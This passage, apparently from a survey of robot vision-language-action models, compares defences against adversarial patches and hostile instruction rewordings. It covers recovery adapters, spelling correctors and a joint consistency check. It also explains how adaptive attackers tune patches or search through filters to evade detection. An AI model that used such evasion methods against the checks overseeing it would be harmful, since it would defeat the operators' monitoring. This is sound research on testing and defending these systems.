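The retraining depends on every new sentence describing the task in the recording it is paired with. If a hostile rewording asks for something else, pairing it with an old recording teaches the robot to disobey it. Q-DIG favours instructions that sometimes succeed, which reduces this risk but may give the policy little practice with the most harmful wordings. The eight styles cover phrasing, such as slang and needless detail, but not the misspelled destinations that the redirection attack relies on. A spelling corrector in front of a retrained policy would cover both phrasing and misspellings.

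Neither a text filter nor a patch detector addresses *RedVLA*'s scenes, in which the instruction is harmless and the hazard is a real object, such as a knife on a bowl. A defence would have to recognise when the robot's next movement is dangerous. These scenes could help train a monitor to do this, but it would also need examples of the robot safely passing a nearby knife.

### Recovering before it is too late

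A defence that acts during a rollout has to start from the state the robot is already in. Enhao Wu and colleagues trained a recovery adapter, a small set of additional weights for OpenVLA-OFT, to continue the task while an EDPA patch is still in view. They collected states that the robot had reached under attack, and kept those from which the original policy succeeded if the patch was removed but failed if it stayed. For each of these states, the adapter learned to take the patched image and output the action that the original policy would choose from the clean image.

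The experiment has no attack detector. A program switches the adapter on at a set time after the patch begins to affect the robot's actions. One chunk of actions lasts 0.4 seconds. The table gives task success with patches that were not used in training.

| Suite and defence | Switched on after one chunk | Switched on after five chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Long, no defence | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Long, recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% |
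| Long, ordinary adversarial training | 48.7% | 21.8% |
| Goal, no defence | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Goal, recovery adapter | 88.1% | 39.3% |
| Goal, ordinary adversarial training | 85.7% | 45.2% |

A delay of 1.6 seconds reduced the adapter's successes by more than half on both suites. Ordinary adversarial training, which pastes patches onto images from normal demonstrations, did about as well as the adapter, so the special states seem to add little. Each run had only 26 or 28 episodes, and Enhao Wu and colleagues don't claim that their adapter is better.

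With the adapter on and no attack, the success rate was 93.3% on Long and 98.9% on Goal, about the same as for the original policy. If that holds in larger tests, an operator could avoid the delay by leaving the adapter on all the time, and wouldn't need a detector to trigger it.

Alternatively, a detector might react before the harm starts. On Long, the patch typically took 58 steps, nearly three seconds, to begin noticeably changing the robot's actions. The joint check examines single images, so it could raise the alarm during that time if the patch is already detectable. This combination still needs to be tested.

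### Attackers who search against the defence

Testing a defence on existing attacks tends to make it look stronger than it is. Let A(δ, D) be the success rate of attack δ against a robot with defence D, and let δ₀ be the best attack on the undefended robot. A test with a fixed attack measures A(δ₀, D), but an attacker who knows about the defence can look for a different δ. Since δ₀ is one of the available choices,

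max_δ A(δ, D) ≥ A(δ₀, D)

A defence that stops the best attack on an undefended robot can still do little against other attacks. For example, if the best attack uses extra punctuation, a filter that removes punctuation would stop it completely, but a misspelling might work just as well. An adaptive test repeats the search for attacks with the defence in place. It still can't prove a defence secure, because the search may miss an attack.

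Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe their filter tests as adaptive, with the whole search running through the filter, but two of their figures are hard to reconcile with that. Their search undoes unnecessary edits, and an extra space is always unnecessary if the filter deletes it. Yet the space filter changed 41.8% of the attack instructions, and the punctuation filter changed 73.6%. These figures would make more sense if the researchers had found the attacks without a filter and applied one afterwards. In that case, an attacker who searched with the spelling corrector in place might succeed more than 31.8% of the time.

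Jiahao Wang and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on the joint check. Both started from UADA's objective of making the robot's actions as wrong as possible. One also penalizes changes to the features of the real arm. The other penalizes a high inconsistency score D, and so assumes the attacker knows exactly how the check works. With a small penalty, the patches still did damage but the check detected them. As the penalty grew, the patches became harder to detect but less damaging, until they did about as much harm as random noise.

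This is good evidence that UADA needs to disturb the arm's appearance. It is weaker evidence about other attacks, because both tests used only UADA, on one model (OpenVLA) and one suite (Spatial). A tougher test would use an objective that targets the bowl, since the resulting patch might do more damage without becoming easier to detect.

The evidence for the trained defences is thinner. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they built their test patches against the retrained encoder or reused patches made for the original. If they reused them, an attacker with the new encoder's weights could cause at least the 65.8% failure rate reported under EDPA. Enhao Wu and colleagues tested their adapter on new patches of the same type, built from different recordings and random seeds. That shows the adapter hadn't just memorised its training patches, but nobody searched for patches that defeat it. The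 equivalent test for retraining on Q-DIG's instructions would be to run Q-DIG again on the retrained policy and see how quickly it finds new failures.

How easily an attacker can adapt to a defence depends partly on the type of search the attack uses. A spelling corrector makes discrete choices between words, which blocks the gradients that a method like GCG needs. SABER can still train against the corrector because it uses only the outcomes of rollouts. To test a text filter against SABER, researchers could place the filter between SABER's agent and the robot, retrain the agent, and compare the result with a random search through the same filter.
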